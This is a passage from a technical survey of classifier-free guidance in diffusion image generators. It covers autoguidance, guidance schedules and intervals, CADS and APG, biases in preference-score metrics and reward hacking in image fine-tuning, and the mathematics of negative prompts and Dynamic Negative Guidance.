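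If guidance improves FID by correcting the model's errors, it should not improve FID for a model without errors. *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (Kynkäänniemi et al., 2024) illustrates this with a one-dimensional example that uses exact predictions. The conditional distribution has two clusters, and plain conditional sampling reproduces both. Guidance at w = 6 only makes the result worse, because it removes one cluster almost entirely.

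Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, tested the explanation on trained models. They argue that training heavily penalizes a network for leaving out training images, so a network of limited capacity spreads its probability too widely. Some of its samples then land in regions with little training data, which it never learned well. The unconditional prediction makes similar but larger mistakes, because it has to cover every class and receives only a small share of the training. In EDM2-S, a small ImageNet model, FID is 2.56 with class labels and 11.67 without them. The difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions therefore points partly toward the class and partly from a worse model toward a better one.

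To separate these effects, they replaced the unconditional prediction with one from a smaller, less trained version of the same model, and gave both networks the same label:

ε_guided = ε_weak(x_t, c) + w · [ε(x_t, c) − ε_weak(x_t, c)]

This method is called autoguidance. It improved FID more than CFG did, even though the bracket no longer compares the wanted class with images in general. This suggests that guidance does more than strengthen the label. The table gives the results for 512 × 512 images, with each method at its best scale.

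| Model | No guidance | CFG | Autoguidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S | 2.56 | 2.23 | 1.34 |
| EDM2-XXL | 1.91 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| EDM2-S without class labels | 11.67 | not applicable | 3.86 |

The last row is the clearest evidence, because a model without labels has no condition to strengthen.

A controlled experiment showed that the weaker model has to make the same kind of error as the main one for guidance to help. The researchers damaged EDM2-S by randomly switching off 5 percent of its internal units, a technique called dropout, which worsened FID from 2.56 to 4.98. They then guided it with a copy that had 10 percent dropout and an FID of 15.00, which brought the result back to 2.55. Guidance also reversed the damage when they added different amounts of noise to the two networks' inputs. But when one network had dropout and the other had noisy inputs, guidance did not help at any scale.

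These experiments show that correcting errors is enough to improve FID, but not that it accounts for all of the improvement from CFG, which also changes how strongly images match the prompt. Karras and colleagues say that autoguidance preserves variety, but they base this on FID and sample pictures, and leave precision and recall for later work. Their only text-to-image evidence is a set of pictures from DeepFloyd IF, in which autoguidance kept more of the original style and layout than CFG did.

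Autoguidance needs a suitable weaker model. Training one for EDM2-S added only 3.6 percent to the training compute, but developers of large generators rarely release early snapshots that could serve as one. *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) proposes using the main model itself, with dropout switched on, as the weaker model. When Karras and colleagues made a guide by artificially degrading an undamaged main model, it did not work at all, so the proposal depends on dropout producing errors similar to the model's real ones.

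### When variety is lost

Guidance removes different kinds of variety at different points in sampling. Most theoretical work on guidance treats the images that match a prompt as a single cluster. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (Jin, Shi and Gu, 2025) instead assumes several clusters, which could be different layouts of a room, and divides sampling into three stages.

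At the start of sampling, noise makes the clusters indistinguishable, so the model's best estimate of the finished image is close to the average of all clusters, weighted by size. Guidance multiplies this average by w. Suppose 70 percent of the matching images lie near +1 and 30 percent near −1. The average is 0.4, and at w = 5 guidance pulls early samples toward 2, far onto the larger cluster's side. Samples that would have ended in the smaller cluster can cross to that side while there is still too much noise to tell the clusters apart.

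In the middle stage, each sample settles into a cluster. Jin and colleagues proved that, with two clusters, samples in a certain region still reach the smaller one, and that this region does not depend on w. The smaller cluster loses samples mainly because the early pull leaves fewer of them in that region. In the last stage, guidance strengthens the pull toward the center of each sample's cluster, making similar samples even more alike. Strong early guidance should therefore reduce global variety, such as layout and viewpoint, and strong late guidance should reduce variety in details.

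The proofs assume that images generated without a prompt follow a single normal distribution and that all clusters of images for a prompt have the same width. The proofs show how variety can disappear, but they can't be used to predict how much a particular model will lose.

Jin and colleagues tested both predictions on Stable Diffusion 3.5. For the early stage, they switched between guidance scales of 3 and 9, in either order, after 10 of the 50 steps. With strong early guidance, pictures of a clean bathroom mostly had large windows and cool colors, and bicycles on a sidewalk nearly all faced sideways. Weak early guidance gave more varied layouts and colors. This comparison uses pictures from a few prompts and has no diversity score.

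One experiment measured how strong guidance late in sampling affects diversity. Every run started from the same noise and used a guidance strength of w = 3 for the first fifth of the steps. Small random changes were then added to the unfinished image, and sampling continued with one of two schedules. One kept w at 3, while the other lowered it to 1 until 60 percent of the steps were done, then raised it to 5. The mean squared difference between the finished images was 0.0103 with constant guidance and 0.0025 with strong late guidance, so the late increase seems to have erased much of the added variation. But the test used only one prompt, and the schedules also differed in the middle steps, so the final steps may not account for the whole difference.

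### Changing when guidance acts

If early guidance reduces overall variety the most, the simplest remedy is to leave it out. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues apply guidance only at intermediate noise levels. Elsewhere they set w = 1, which turns guidance off but still conditions each step on the prompt. In their one-dimensional example, turning guidance off at high noise restored the missing cluster.

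Restricting guidance to an interval improved FID for EDM2-S from 2.23 to 1.68, and the best scale rose from w = 1.4 to w = 2.1. For the larger EDM2-XXL, FID improved from 1.81 to 1.40 with guidance in only 6 of 32 steps. In measurements with DINOv2 features, most of the improvement came from higher recall, while precision hardly changed. The generated images therefore cover more of the range of real images without a clear loss in individual realism.

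The method has an upper and a lower noise limit, and the upper one matters more. Compositions become simple and repetitive if it is too high and cluttered if it is too low. Guidance at low noise made little difference, so leaving it out mainly saves computation. Switching guidance on or off at one step at a time underestimated the harm, which suggests that the damage builds up over consecutive steps. When FID was computed from DINOv2 features instead of the standard ones, the best interval shifted to higher noise levels and the best guidance was stronger. For Stable Diffusion XL, the researchers chose the interval and a scale of 16 by eye. Compositions were more varied and colors more natural than with constant guidance, and sampling was over 20 percent faster.

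Karras and colleagues found that restricting autoguidance to an interval of noise levels reduced its benefit. This fits their explanation. At high noise, predictions with and without a prompt can differ greatly in content, but the two networks in autoguidance are trained to model the same distribution, so there is less reason to turn guidance off early in sampling.

A schedule changes the guidance weight w gradually instead of switching it on and off. Wang and colleagues first removed guidance from one short stretch of sampling at a time in a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small labeled images. FID improved when they removed guidance early and worsened when they removed it late. They then compared six schedules with the same total guidance. Schedules that increased guidance during sampling beat constant guidance, and schedules that decreased it did worse.

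A fair comparison of guidance schedules uses settings with similar prompt adherence, since any method can gain diversity by weakening the prompt's influence. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, constant guidance at w = 8 and a linearly increasing schedule averaging w = 10 both had a CLIP score of about 27.8, but the linear schedule had a better FID (14.2 compared with 16.8) and slightly higher diversity (1.08 compared with 1.05). In a study with 54 participants, over 60 percent found images from increasing schedules more realistic and better matched to the prompt, and about 80 percent found them more diverse.

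Too little early guidance causes other problems. At an average of w = 2, the linear schedule had an FID of 14.6, worse than the 11.7 for constant guidance. Some images also had structural errors, such as people with a third leg. Wang and colleagues reduced these problems by setting a minimum guidance scale. In Stable Diffusion XL, a minimum of 4 lowered the best FID to 18.2, from 24.4 with constant guidance. But the best minimum was 2 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.5 for Stable Diffusion 3, so the minimum needs to be tuned for each model.

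The studies agree that guidance should be weaker at the beginning, but they disagree about the end. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found late guidance mostly unnecessary, and Jin and colleagues found that it can erase detail. But when Wang and colleagues removed guidance from the last 30 percent of steps in Stable Diffusion 1.5 at w = 8, FID rose from 16.8 to 19.2. When they made it 1.5 times stronger in those steps, FID fell to 16.2. The disagreement may come partly from differences in the models and in how the studies define "late". Late guidance could also improve FID while making the images for each prompt more alike.

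Jin and colleagues compared three guidance schedules with the same average scale of 9: constant guidance, guidance that rises to a peak midway through sampling and then falls, and guidance applied only during a limited interval. They generated 16 images for each of 1,000 prompts and measured diversity with LPIPS, which measures how far apart images are in a neural network's features.

| Guidance | FID, 10 steps | Diversity, 10 steps | FID, 20 steps | Diversity, 20 steps |
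|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 39.0 | 1.08 | 29.1 | 1.20 |
| Peak in the middle | 30.3 | 1.22 | 28.5 | 1.23 |
| Limited interval | 28.4 | 1.16 | 25.4 | 1.20 |

The advantage in diversity is large with 10 steps but small or absent with 20, so much of it may come from avoiding the breakdown of strong constant guidance when the sampler takes few, coarse steps. The diversity scores also fit the three-stage account only loosely. With constant guidance and 10 steps, diversity did not fall steadily as w increased from 3 to 9. An early peak in the guidance schedule gave more diverse images than a late one (1.22 compared with 1.16) but a worse FID (31.7 compared with 27.1). An early peak may preserve differences in detail while reducing differences in layout, and a single diversity score can't separate the two.

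Another way to weaken early guidance is to add random noise to the vector that represents the prompt or class label, as *CADS* (Sadat, Buhmann and colleagues, 2023) does. The noise is strong at the start, so the condition has almost no effect, and it fades to zero before the end. Different samples therefore receive different versions of the same condition while their layout is forming. Each cell below gives the result without CADS, then with it, at the same guidance scale.

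| Model or task | w | FID | Precision | Recall | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL/2, ImageNet 256 × 256 | 5 | 20.8, 9.5 | 0.92, 0.82 | 0.32, 0.62 | 5.1, 8.0 |
| Stable Diffusion | 9 | 49.5, 44.2 | 0.67, 0.63 | 0.25, 0.37 | 4.8, 6.4 |
| People in a given pose (DeepFashion) | 4 | 16.4, 7.7 | 0.90, 0.77 | 0.02, 0.48 | 1.0, 2.3 |

Recall and the Vendi score rise in every row, but precision falls, so some of the added variety comes with less realistic images. Without CADS, the DeepFashion model produced practically the same picture every time for a given pose, as its Vendi score indicates. The model was trained on only about 10,000 images, and its outputs varied little even at low guidance scales, so guidance was not the only cause of the low diversity.

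Comparing the methods at a high guidance scale also exaggerates the benefit, because users could choose a lower scale. With tuned settings on DiT-XL/2 at 512 × 512, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues measured an FID of 3.04 for ordinary CFG and 2.40 for the limited interval, while the CADS paper reported 2.31 for its own method. Both changes seem to help, but the difference between 2.40 and 2.31 is too small to rank them across separate studies.

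Sadat and colleagues also tried lowering w early instead of adding noise to the condition. This increased diversity, but less than CADS did. They lowered w toward 0, where the prompt has no effect, while Kynkäänniemi and colleagues never went below w = 1. This may be why a simple change in w worked better in the later study.

### Changing what guidance adds

Strong guidance also makes colors unnaturally vivid. In *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models*, Sadat, Hilliges and Weber (2024) convert the model's outputs into estimates of the clean image, with and without the prompt. They split the difference between the two estimates into a part parallel to the estimate with the prompt and a part orthogonal to it. They traced the vivid colors to the parallel part, which rescales the whole image, while the orthogonal part changes the image's content.

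In a made-up example with two pixels, the conditional estimate is (0.8, 0.4) and the difference is (0.3, −0.1). The parallel part of the difference is (0.2, 0.1) and the orthogonal part is (0.1, −0.2). At w = 5, guidance adds four times the difference. Adding only the parallel part gives (1.6, 0.8), double the original estimate. If 0 is middle gray, this doubling pushes both pixels toward the extremes, which raises the contrast without adding new content. Adding only the orthogonal part gives (1.2, −0.4), which changes how the pixels relate to each other.

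Adaptive projected guidance (APG) keeps the orthogonal part of the difference and shrinks or removes the parallel part. It also limits the length of the difference so that no single step moves the image too far. To keep guidance from repeatedly pushing in the same direction, it subtracts a fraction of the differences from earlier steps. None of this requires extra runs of the network. Each cell gives the result for CFG, then for APG.

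| Model | w | FID | Precision | Recall | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S | 4 | 10.4, 6.5 | 0.85, 0.85 | 0.48, 0.62 | 0.46, 0.33 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 4 | 19.1, 9.3 | 0.92, 0.89 | 0.35, 0.56 | 0.37, 0.30 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 10 | 27.5, 22.2 | 0.65, 0.67 | 0.41, 0.49 | 0.36, 0.27 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 15 | 26.3, 25.4 | 0.62, 0.64 | 0.49, 0.50 | 0.28, 0.18 |

APG recovers a good deal of coverage in the ImageNet models but almost none in Stable Diffusion XL, where the main benefit is more natural color. It reduces the harm from strong guidance but doesn't eliminate it. With APG at w = 4, EDM2-S has an FID of 6.5, far worse than the 2.23 it reaches with ordinary CFG at w = 1.4, although the two figures come from separate evaluations.

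APG's effect on color may also depend on the model or settings. When Jin and colleagues ran APG on Stable Diffusion 3.5 with 10 steps at w = 9, it lowered FID from 39.0 to 35.0 but left saturation at about 0.57. Their own guidance schedule, which peaks in the middle, reduced saturation to 0.30.

Changes to the guidance term can complement changes to its timing. *Guidance in the Frequency Domain Enables High-Fidelity Sampling at Low CFG Scales* (2025) splits the guidance term by spatial frequency, which separates coarse structure from fine detail. On DiT-XL/2, combining this method with CADS gave better results than either alone. Adding APG's projection also made colors more realistic and reduced artifacts.

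Distilled models, which learn to reproduce a slower model's results in fewer steps, can limit which remedies can be used. Sadat and colleagues report that APG works with SDXL-Lightning, a distilled version of Stable Diffusion XL. But some distilled models produce the guided prediction directly in a single run, so APG has no separate difference to split. CADS could in principle still be used with these models because it changes only the prompt's representation.

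## Preference scores that rise while images get worse

Researchers who propose new guidance methods for text-to-image models now judge them mainly with preference models, networks that estimate how much people would like an image made for a given prompt. *Guidance Matters* (2026) shows that these scores tend to rise with the guidance scale even after the images have started to deteriorate. In one example, Stable Diffusion XL drew an astronaut riding a horse at four guidance scales (w). The preference model HPS v2 scored the image 31.45 at w = 5.5, 32.23 at w = 10, 32.57 at w = 15 and 32.60 at w = 20, while the image became oversaturated. The score rose by 1.15 in total, whereas the best of eight other guidance methods in the same study beat ordinary CFG by an average of only 0.8 over 100 prompts.

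### What preference models learn from votes

A preference model is trained on pairs of images for the same prompt, each pair labeled with the image a person preferred. It gives every image a score r, and training raises the scores of preferred images relative to rejected ones. In the common Bradley–Terry form, the predicted probability that a person prefers image A to image B is 1/(1 + e^(r_B − r_A)), so if A scores 1 point higher than B, the probability is about 73 percent.

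ImageReward is adapted from the vision-language model BLIP, and PickScore and HPS v2 are adapted from CLIP. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) report in *Follow-Your-Preference++* that ImageReward was trained on 137,000 preference samples, PickScore on over 500,000, and HPS v2 on 798,000 choices about 433,000 image pairs. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) reports that PickScore's votes came from a web application whose users wrote their own prompts, while the prompts for HPS v2 came from existing collections.

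If voters tend to choose the more colorful of two images, a model trained to predict their votes can learn to score vivid colors higher. Yuan and colleagues looked for this tendency by having GPT-4 rate 1,000 pairs from each of two datasets. In the data for HPS v2, winning images scored 4.1 points higher than losing ones for color and 1.4 points higher for brightness. In the data for PickScore, winners scored 0.2 points lower for color and almost the same for brightness, so preference models trained on different votes can learn to favor different qualities.

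*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found signs that preference models have also inherited a bias toward attractive faces from their raters. ImageReward was less affected, perhaps because its instructions to raters put the least emphasis on personal taste.

### Comparing methods at the same effective scale

A new guidance method can win on these scores simply by making guidance stronger. To detect this, *Guidance Matters* measures how far each method pushes in CFG's own direction. Let d be the conditional prediction minus the unconditional one, and let ε* be the noise prediction that the new method uses. Its push away from the unconditional prediction splits into two parts:

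ε* − ε(x_t) = w_eff · d + (a part orthogonal to d)

The effective guidance scale w_eff is the dot product of the left side with d, divided by the squared length of d. For ordinary CFG the orthogonal part is zero and w_eff equals w. (APG uses a different split, relative to the estimated image.)

In the three-pixel example from the first section, the predictions were (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) without the prompt and (0.6, 0.0, 0.4) with it, so their difference d is (0.2, −0.2, 0). Suppose a new method outputs (1.1, −0.3, 0.5). Its push from the prediction without the prompt is (0.7, −0.5, 0.1), which splits into 3 · d = (0.6, −0.6, 0) and an orthogonal part (0.1, 0.1, 0.1). A fair comparison is therefore with CFG at w = 3, whatever the method's nominal setting.

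The researchers average w_eff over all sampling steps. If a method changes the sample directly, they work out which noise prediction would have produced the same step. They compute a win rate, the share of prompts for which a metric scores the new method's image above CFG's. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion XL on 100 prompts from Pick-a-Pic, the dataset behind PickScore. "Before" compares each method with CFG at w = 5.5, and "after" with CFG at the method's effective scale.

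| Method | Effective scale | HPS v2, before | HPS v2, after | Five-metric average, before | Five-metric average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Sampling | 13.5 | 90% | 74% | 73% | 69% |
| CFG++ | 8.9 | 82% | 68% | 61% | 58% |
| SAG | 8.1 | 75% | 59% | 60% | 52% |
| TDG | 8.3 | 62% | 48% | 57% | 48% |
| SEG | 6.1 | 60% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| PAG | 6.0 | 61% | 48% | 52% | 45% |
| FreeU | 7.5 | 52% | 42% | 46% | 40% |
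| APG | 15.1 | 20% | 20% | 41% | 38% |

With 100 prompts, a win rate near 50 percent has a standard error of about 5 points, so several of these methods are practically tied with matched CFG. Results were similar on a set of 3,200 prompts, where Z-Sampling's win rate on HPS v2 fell from 91 to 72 percent after matching. Z-Sampling repeatedly denoises the image with normal guidance and then adds noise back with weaker guidance. The gap between the two raises its effective guidance scale. Z-Sampling still wins clearly against matched CFG, so stronger guidance does not explain its whole advantage.

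But a higher preference score after matching does not establish that the images are better, because an orthogonal push that made colors more vivid would also raise the same metric. On 30,000 COCO captions, Z-Sampling had a higher HPS v2 score than matched CFG (29.6 compared with 29.2) but a worse FID (17.3 compared with 14.2).

TDG is a decoy that the researchers built to exploit the bias. It replaces half of the prompt's tokens with empty ones to get a third, weaker prediction, then adds the difference between the full-prompt and weakened-prompt predictions to the usual guidance. The paper's appendix gives a plausible rationale, that a third prediction lets the sampler search a plane instead of a line. The researchers chose TDG's settings to maximize its HPS v2 win rate. Those settings multiply the total guidance weight by 1.8, from 5.5 to 9.9, which builds much of the extra strength into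 the formula. TDG beat CFG on 62 percent of prompts before matching and 48 percent after.

APG has the opposite problem. It reduces oversaturation, but its images scored higher than CFG's on HPS v2 for only 20 percent of prompts. *Guidance Matters* concludes that the metric penalizes APG for its more natural colors. This is plausible, since Sadat and colleagues had earlier found that APG improved FID, but the numbers in *Guidance Matters* are hard to reconcile. APG's average HPS v2 score on these prompts was 28.70, slightly above the 28.51 for CFG at w = 5.5, even though APG lost on most of them.

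### Which metrics escape the bias

*Guidance Matters* contradicts itself about PickScore. The caption of its main figure lists PickScore as an exception to the bias between w = 5.5 and w = 20, while the discussion names it among the metrics that large scales affect most. The win rates help to settle this. If a metric favors strong guidance, a method's win rate should drop when its opponent becomes CFG at a higher scale. Averaging the drop over the eight methods gives these results, in percentage points:

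| Metric | Pick-a-Pic | DrawBench | HPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS v2 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 11.5 |
| ImageReward | 11.5 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| CLIP score | 6.3 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| PickScore | 1.4 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Aesthetic score | −1.4 | 0.5 | −3.1 |

PickScore favors stronger guidance here, but much less than HPS v2 does. The result also depends on the generator. PickScore rated the stronger guidance lower in Stable Diffusion 3.5, where matching raised the win rates of all three methods tested on Pick-a-Pic prompts by 6 to 9 points. HPS v3, a newer model trained on 1.5 million pairs, is still biased toward stronger guidance. Its average score for CFG rose from 6.8 at w = 5.5 to 7.6 at w = 8.9.

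Only the aesthetic score, which rates an image without using the prompt, mostly avoids this bias. *Guidance Matters* calls it a fair metric, but that does not make it a good measure of quality. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) tested metrics on 202 pairs in which only one image had visible defects. The aesthetic score was higher for the clean image in 42 percent of pairs, which is worse than chance, compared with 53 percent for HPS v2 and 68 percent for ImageReward.

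### Evidence that the images get worse

*Guidance Matters* includes no human ratings, so its claim that quality falls depends on sample pictures and automatic measures. To separate the effect of color from that of guidance, the researchers changed only the saturation of 20 real photographs and scored each version. HPS v2 and ImageReward scores each rose significantly with saturation for 14 of them. If the changes included lowering the saturation, some of this rise could come from reasonably low scores for faded pictures. But the test shows that color alone can raise a score without any improvement in the content or the match to the prompt.

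Other measures suggest that stronger guidance brings real gains as well as losses. GenEval, which checks whether the requested objects, counts, colors and positions appear, rose from 55.8 percent at w = 5.5 to 59.6 percent at w = 14.1. On another benchmark, raising w from 5.5 to 10 improved prompt alignment from 0.56 to 0.59 but lowered diversity from 0.44 to 0.40. FID on COCO was worse at higher scales but did not rise steadily. It was 13.6 at w = 5.5, 16.1 at w = 9.0 and 14.2 at w = 10.8, so the runs probably differed in something besides w. A rising preference score therefore seems to reflect both better prompt adherence and a bias toward vivid color, and it does not measure the loss of variety.

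### Steering toward a preference score

In these experiments, the score rose as a side effect of guidance. Other methods aim at it directly. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Gradient Guidance for Test-Time Multi-Preference Alignment of Diffusion Models*, use the arithmetic of CFG with different models instead of different prompts:

ε_guided = ε_anchor + γ · [ε_favored − ε_unfavored]

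In one experiment, the favored model was a version of Stable Diffusion XL fine-tuned on Pick-a-Pic with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preferred and rejected images without a separate reward model. The original model was both the anchor and the unfavored model, so γ = 0 gives the original and γ = 1 gives the DPO version. As γ increased, PickScore rose and then fell. The researchers chose γ = 0.75 using validation prompts. On test prompts, PickScore was 22.48 at that value, 22.41 for the DPO version and 22.11 for the original.

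The target score itself fell here, which was some sign that the steering was too strong. The researchers also plotted the CLIP score, the aesthetic score and two more preference models against γ, but none of these measures realism or safety separately. They did measure both for the DPO version over 500 prompts. The share of images that passed a safety filter fell from 95.8 to 93.2 percent, and a CLIP-based measure of photographic style fell from 3.50 to 3.06. The confidence intervals overlap, so these declines are only suggestive. The safety result is consistent with other work, as *Beyond the Dirac Delta* warns that training on PickScore can produce more sexual or otherwise unsafe images from innocent prompts. The researchers avoided these losses when they combined five pairs of models, including pairs for safety and realism. PickScore rose about as much, and the safety and realism measures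 both improved.

*Steepest Guidance* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) needs no fine-tuned model. At each guided step, the sampler estimates several finished images that the current noisy one could become, scores them, and pushes the sample toward the higher-scoring ones with strength λ. The paper proves that, with exact calculations, the KL divergence between the guided and unguided sampling trajectories is λ/2 times the gain in reward, so the divergence per unit of reward gained grows with λ.

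For a prompt asking for a portrait photo of a lion, the method raised ImageReward from 0.05 to 1.66 in the FLUX.1 generator when ImageReward was the target, and PickScore from 21.45 to 22.62 when PickScore was. The researchers chose the strength, λ, by searching for the highest target score. In 10 of 12 searches with these two targets, the best λ was below the strongest setting, which suggests that more strength often stopped raising even the target score. They report no independent measure of quality for these runs, so it is unknown whether the images got better or worse. They did report ImageReward for runs where the target was how blue an image is. It fell as the images got bluer, and a version of the method that penalizes departures from the original model reduced the drop.

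### Training on a preference score

Fine-tuning can change a model's weights so that its images score higher. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines "reward hacking" as a rise in the score while people judge the images to be worse. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for scores that rise without a matching improvement in perceived quality. Only the broader definition applies when quality has not been shown to fall.

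Hong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two sizes of Janus-Pro, which generates images token by token instead of by diffusion. With HPS v2 as the reward, the smaller model's HPS v2 and aesthetic scores rose, while measures of composition and consistency with the prompt fell. Colors became oversaturated, and soon after 1,200 training steps the metrics collapsed. The images also contained duplicated limbs and distorted objects, which HPS v2 barely penalizes. GPT-4o, acting as an independent judge, gave these ratings:

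| Model and reward | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, untrained | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| 1B, HPS v2 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 7B, untrained | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 7B, HPS v2 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| 7B, HPS v2 and defect penalty | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

"Untrained" means without this reinforcement learning. Judged realism fell only in the larger model. The smaller one started with much worse images, so training on the same reward may still have corrected more errors than it introduced, much as moderate guidance can improve FID. For the defect penalty, a vision-language model checks each image for visible flaws. Adding this penalty raised realism well above the starting point but lowered aesthetics somewhat.

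Yuan and colleagues found a clearer split between a preference score and an independent judge, GPT-4. They trained two diffusion-based models that fill in missing parts of pictures. For each training example, they used a preference model to pick the best and worst of 16 candidates, then trained the generator on that pair with DPO. As they scaled up training with HPS v2 as the preference model, four automatic scores kept improving, but GPT-4's ratings dropped markedly in the later stages.

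The harm depended on the generator's existing style. HPS v2 made BrushNet's already vibrant images too bright and unnaturally vivid, but it improved the plainer images from FLUX.1 Fill. With PickScore as the selector, BrushNet's HPS v2 score fell from 27.5 to 27.3 even though GPT-4's rating rose from 79.4 to 82.7. Selecting pairs by their average rank across several preference models gave more reliable improvements, though Yuan and colleagues found that this did not fully prevent reward hacking.

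Developers can also try to correct the bias when they train the preference model. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes one trained on about 5 million votes from the Arena leaderboard, where people compare the outputs of different generators. During training, the developers randomly changed each image's brightness, contrast and saturation, which makes vivid color a less reliable clue to which image voters preferred. When they used the model as a reward, they still added a separate penalty for reward hacking they had observed.

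## Negative prompts: subtraction during sampling

Text-to-image models handle the word "without" poorly. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu et al., 2024) gives the example of a gentleman from the 1800s "without a mustache", whom Stable Diffusion will almost certainly draw with one. Many image generators therefore accept a negative prompt, a second text that describes what the user does not want. The sampler subtracts the prediction for this text at every step, without changing the model's weights.

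### Two rules for subtracting

The standard rule puts the prediction for the negative prompt, c₋, where CFG has the unconditional one:

ε_guided = ε(x_t, c₋) + w · [ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t, c₋)]

*VSF* (2025) credits the user community with this discovery. The rule needs no more computation than ordinary CFG, because the negative prediction replaces one the sampler would have computed anyway. The scale w controls both the pull toward the prompt and the push away from the negative prompt, so users can't adjust them separately.

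A variant keeps the unconditional prediction as the starting point, or anchor, and needs a third run of the network at each step:

ε_guided = ε(x_t) + w · [ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t, c₋)]

Other methods give the negative term its own weight. *Concept Removal Guidance* (Choi, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses "negative prompting" to mean subtracting a fixed multiple of ε(x_t, c₋) − ε(x_t) from the prediction for the prompt. Baselines called "negative prompting" can therefore differ between papers.

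In the three-pixel example from the first section, the noise predictions were (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) without a prompt and (0.6, 0.0, 0.4) with it. Suppose the negative prompt gives (0.5, 0.1, 0.8). At w = 3 the rules give:

| Rule | Guided noise prediction |
|---|---|
| CFG without a negative prompt | (1.0, −0.4, 0.4) |
| Standard negative prompt | (0.8, −0.2, −0.4) |
| Unconditional anchor | (0.7, −0.1, −0.8) |

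In the third pixel, only the negative prompt's prediction differs from the unconditional one, and both rules push the value far from 0.8. In the other two pixels, the negative prompt shifts the prediction in the same direction as the prompt, so subtracting that shift also weakens the prompt's effect.

### Subtraction is not exclusion

Excluding a concept would ideally leave all other images as likely, relative to each other, as they were before. Subtraction does not do this, as a one-pixel model shows. Suppose the pixel x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 over all images, while images of the unwanted concept have mean 1 and variance 0.5. With an empty prompt, the standard rule follows the score of the tilted distribution

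p(x)^(1+s) · p(x | c₋)^(−s) / Z

where s = w − 1 as before. Up to a constant, its log-density is

−(1 + s) · x²/2 + s · (x − 1)² = −(1 − s) · x²/2 − 2s · x + constant

For s below 1, this is a normal distribution with mean −2s/(1 − s) and variance 1/(1 − s). At s = 0.5 the mean is −2 and the variance is 2, so a typical sample lies where only a few percent of the original images did. At s = 1 the squared term vanishes and the density is proportional to e^(−2x), which grows without bound as x decreases. No constant Z can make the probabilities sum to 1, so the distribution doesn't exist for s = 1 or any larger s. Setting s = 1 corresponds to w = 2, while the recommended setting for Stable Diffusion 1.5 is w = 7.5.

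A prompt usually makes this less of a problem. If the prompt and the negative prompt both describe normal distributions, and the prompt's is no wider than the negative prompt's, the tilted distribution exists at every w. When it doesn't exist, the sampler still runs without error, because each step is ordinary arithmetic. For this example at s = 1, solving the equations of the deterministic DDIM sampler gives samples with mean −1.57 and variance 2.

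Exact exclusion changes the distribution much less than subtraction does. If the concept makes up 20 percent of p(x), the overall mean of 0 equals 0.2 · 1 + 0.8 · m, where m is the mean of the remaining images. So m = −0.25, and a similar calculation gives a variance of 0.81. Subtraction at s = 0.5 moves the mean eight times as far.

### Making the push depend on the image

The score for exact exclusion shows what subtraction gets wrong. Images without the concept have a density proportional to p(x) · [1 − p(c₋ | x)], where p(c₋ | x) is the probability that image x shows the concept. The score of this density is

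∇ log p(x) + ∇ log [1 − p(c₋ | x)]

By the chain rule, the second term equals −∇p(c₋ | x) / [1 − p(c₋ | x)]. Since ∇p = p · ∇ log p, and Bayes' rule turns ∇ log p(c₋ | x) into a difference of two scores, the exclusion score is

∇ log p(x) − p(c₋ | x) / [1 − p(c₋ | x)] · [∇ log p(x | c₋) − ∇ log p(x)]

A negative prompt subtracts the bracketed term at the end. Exclusion multiplies this term by the odds that the concept is present, whereas plain subtraction multiplies it by a constant. The table compares the two pushes in the one-pixel example. Negative values point away from the concept.

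| x | Probability of the concept | Subtraction, s = 0.5 | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.0003 | −2.00 | −0.001 |
| 0 | 0.10 | −1.00 | −0.23 |
| 1 | 0.47 | −0.50 | −0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.68 | −0.25 | −1.06 |

Subtracting a negative prompt pushes the sample hardest where the concept is almost absent and more weakly as the concept becomes more likely, which is the opposite of what is needed to exclude it.

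Koulischer and colleagues derived this score and built Dynamic Negative Guidance (DNG) on it. A diffusion model does not output p(c₋ | x_t), so DNG estimates it during sampling. It starts from a low guess, such as 1 percent. At each step the model gives two estimates of where the next, slightly cleaner image should lie: μ without the concept and μ₋ with it. DNG then checks which of them was closer to the image that the sampler produced:

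log p(c₋ | x_(t−1)) = log p(c₋ | x_t) + [‖x_(t−1) − μ‖² − ‖x_(t−1) − μ₋‖²] / (2σ_t²)

If the new image is closer to μ₋, the estimated probability rises, and the subtraction gets stronger at the next step. The unconditional model can denoise any image reasonably well, but the prediction conditioned on the concept can be far off when the concept is absent. Evidence against the concept therefore tends to be much stronger than evidence for it. To compensate, DNG shrinks each update, to about a fifth of its size in most experiments, and can add a small bias toward detecting the concept. It also keeps the probability within fixed limits.

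DNG was first tested on removing single classes from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Each test combined a model of all classes with a model trained only on the unwanted class. When each method was set to let through almost no unwanted images, DNG kept the other classes better balanced than plain subtraction did and had a better FID. This held for all four classes tested in each dataset.

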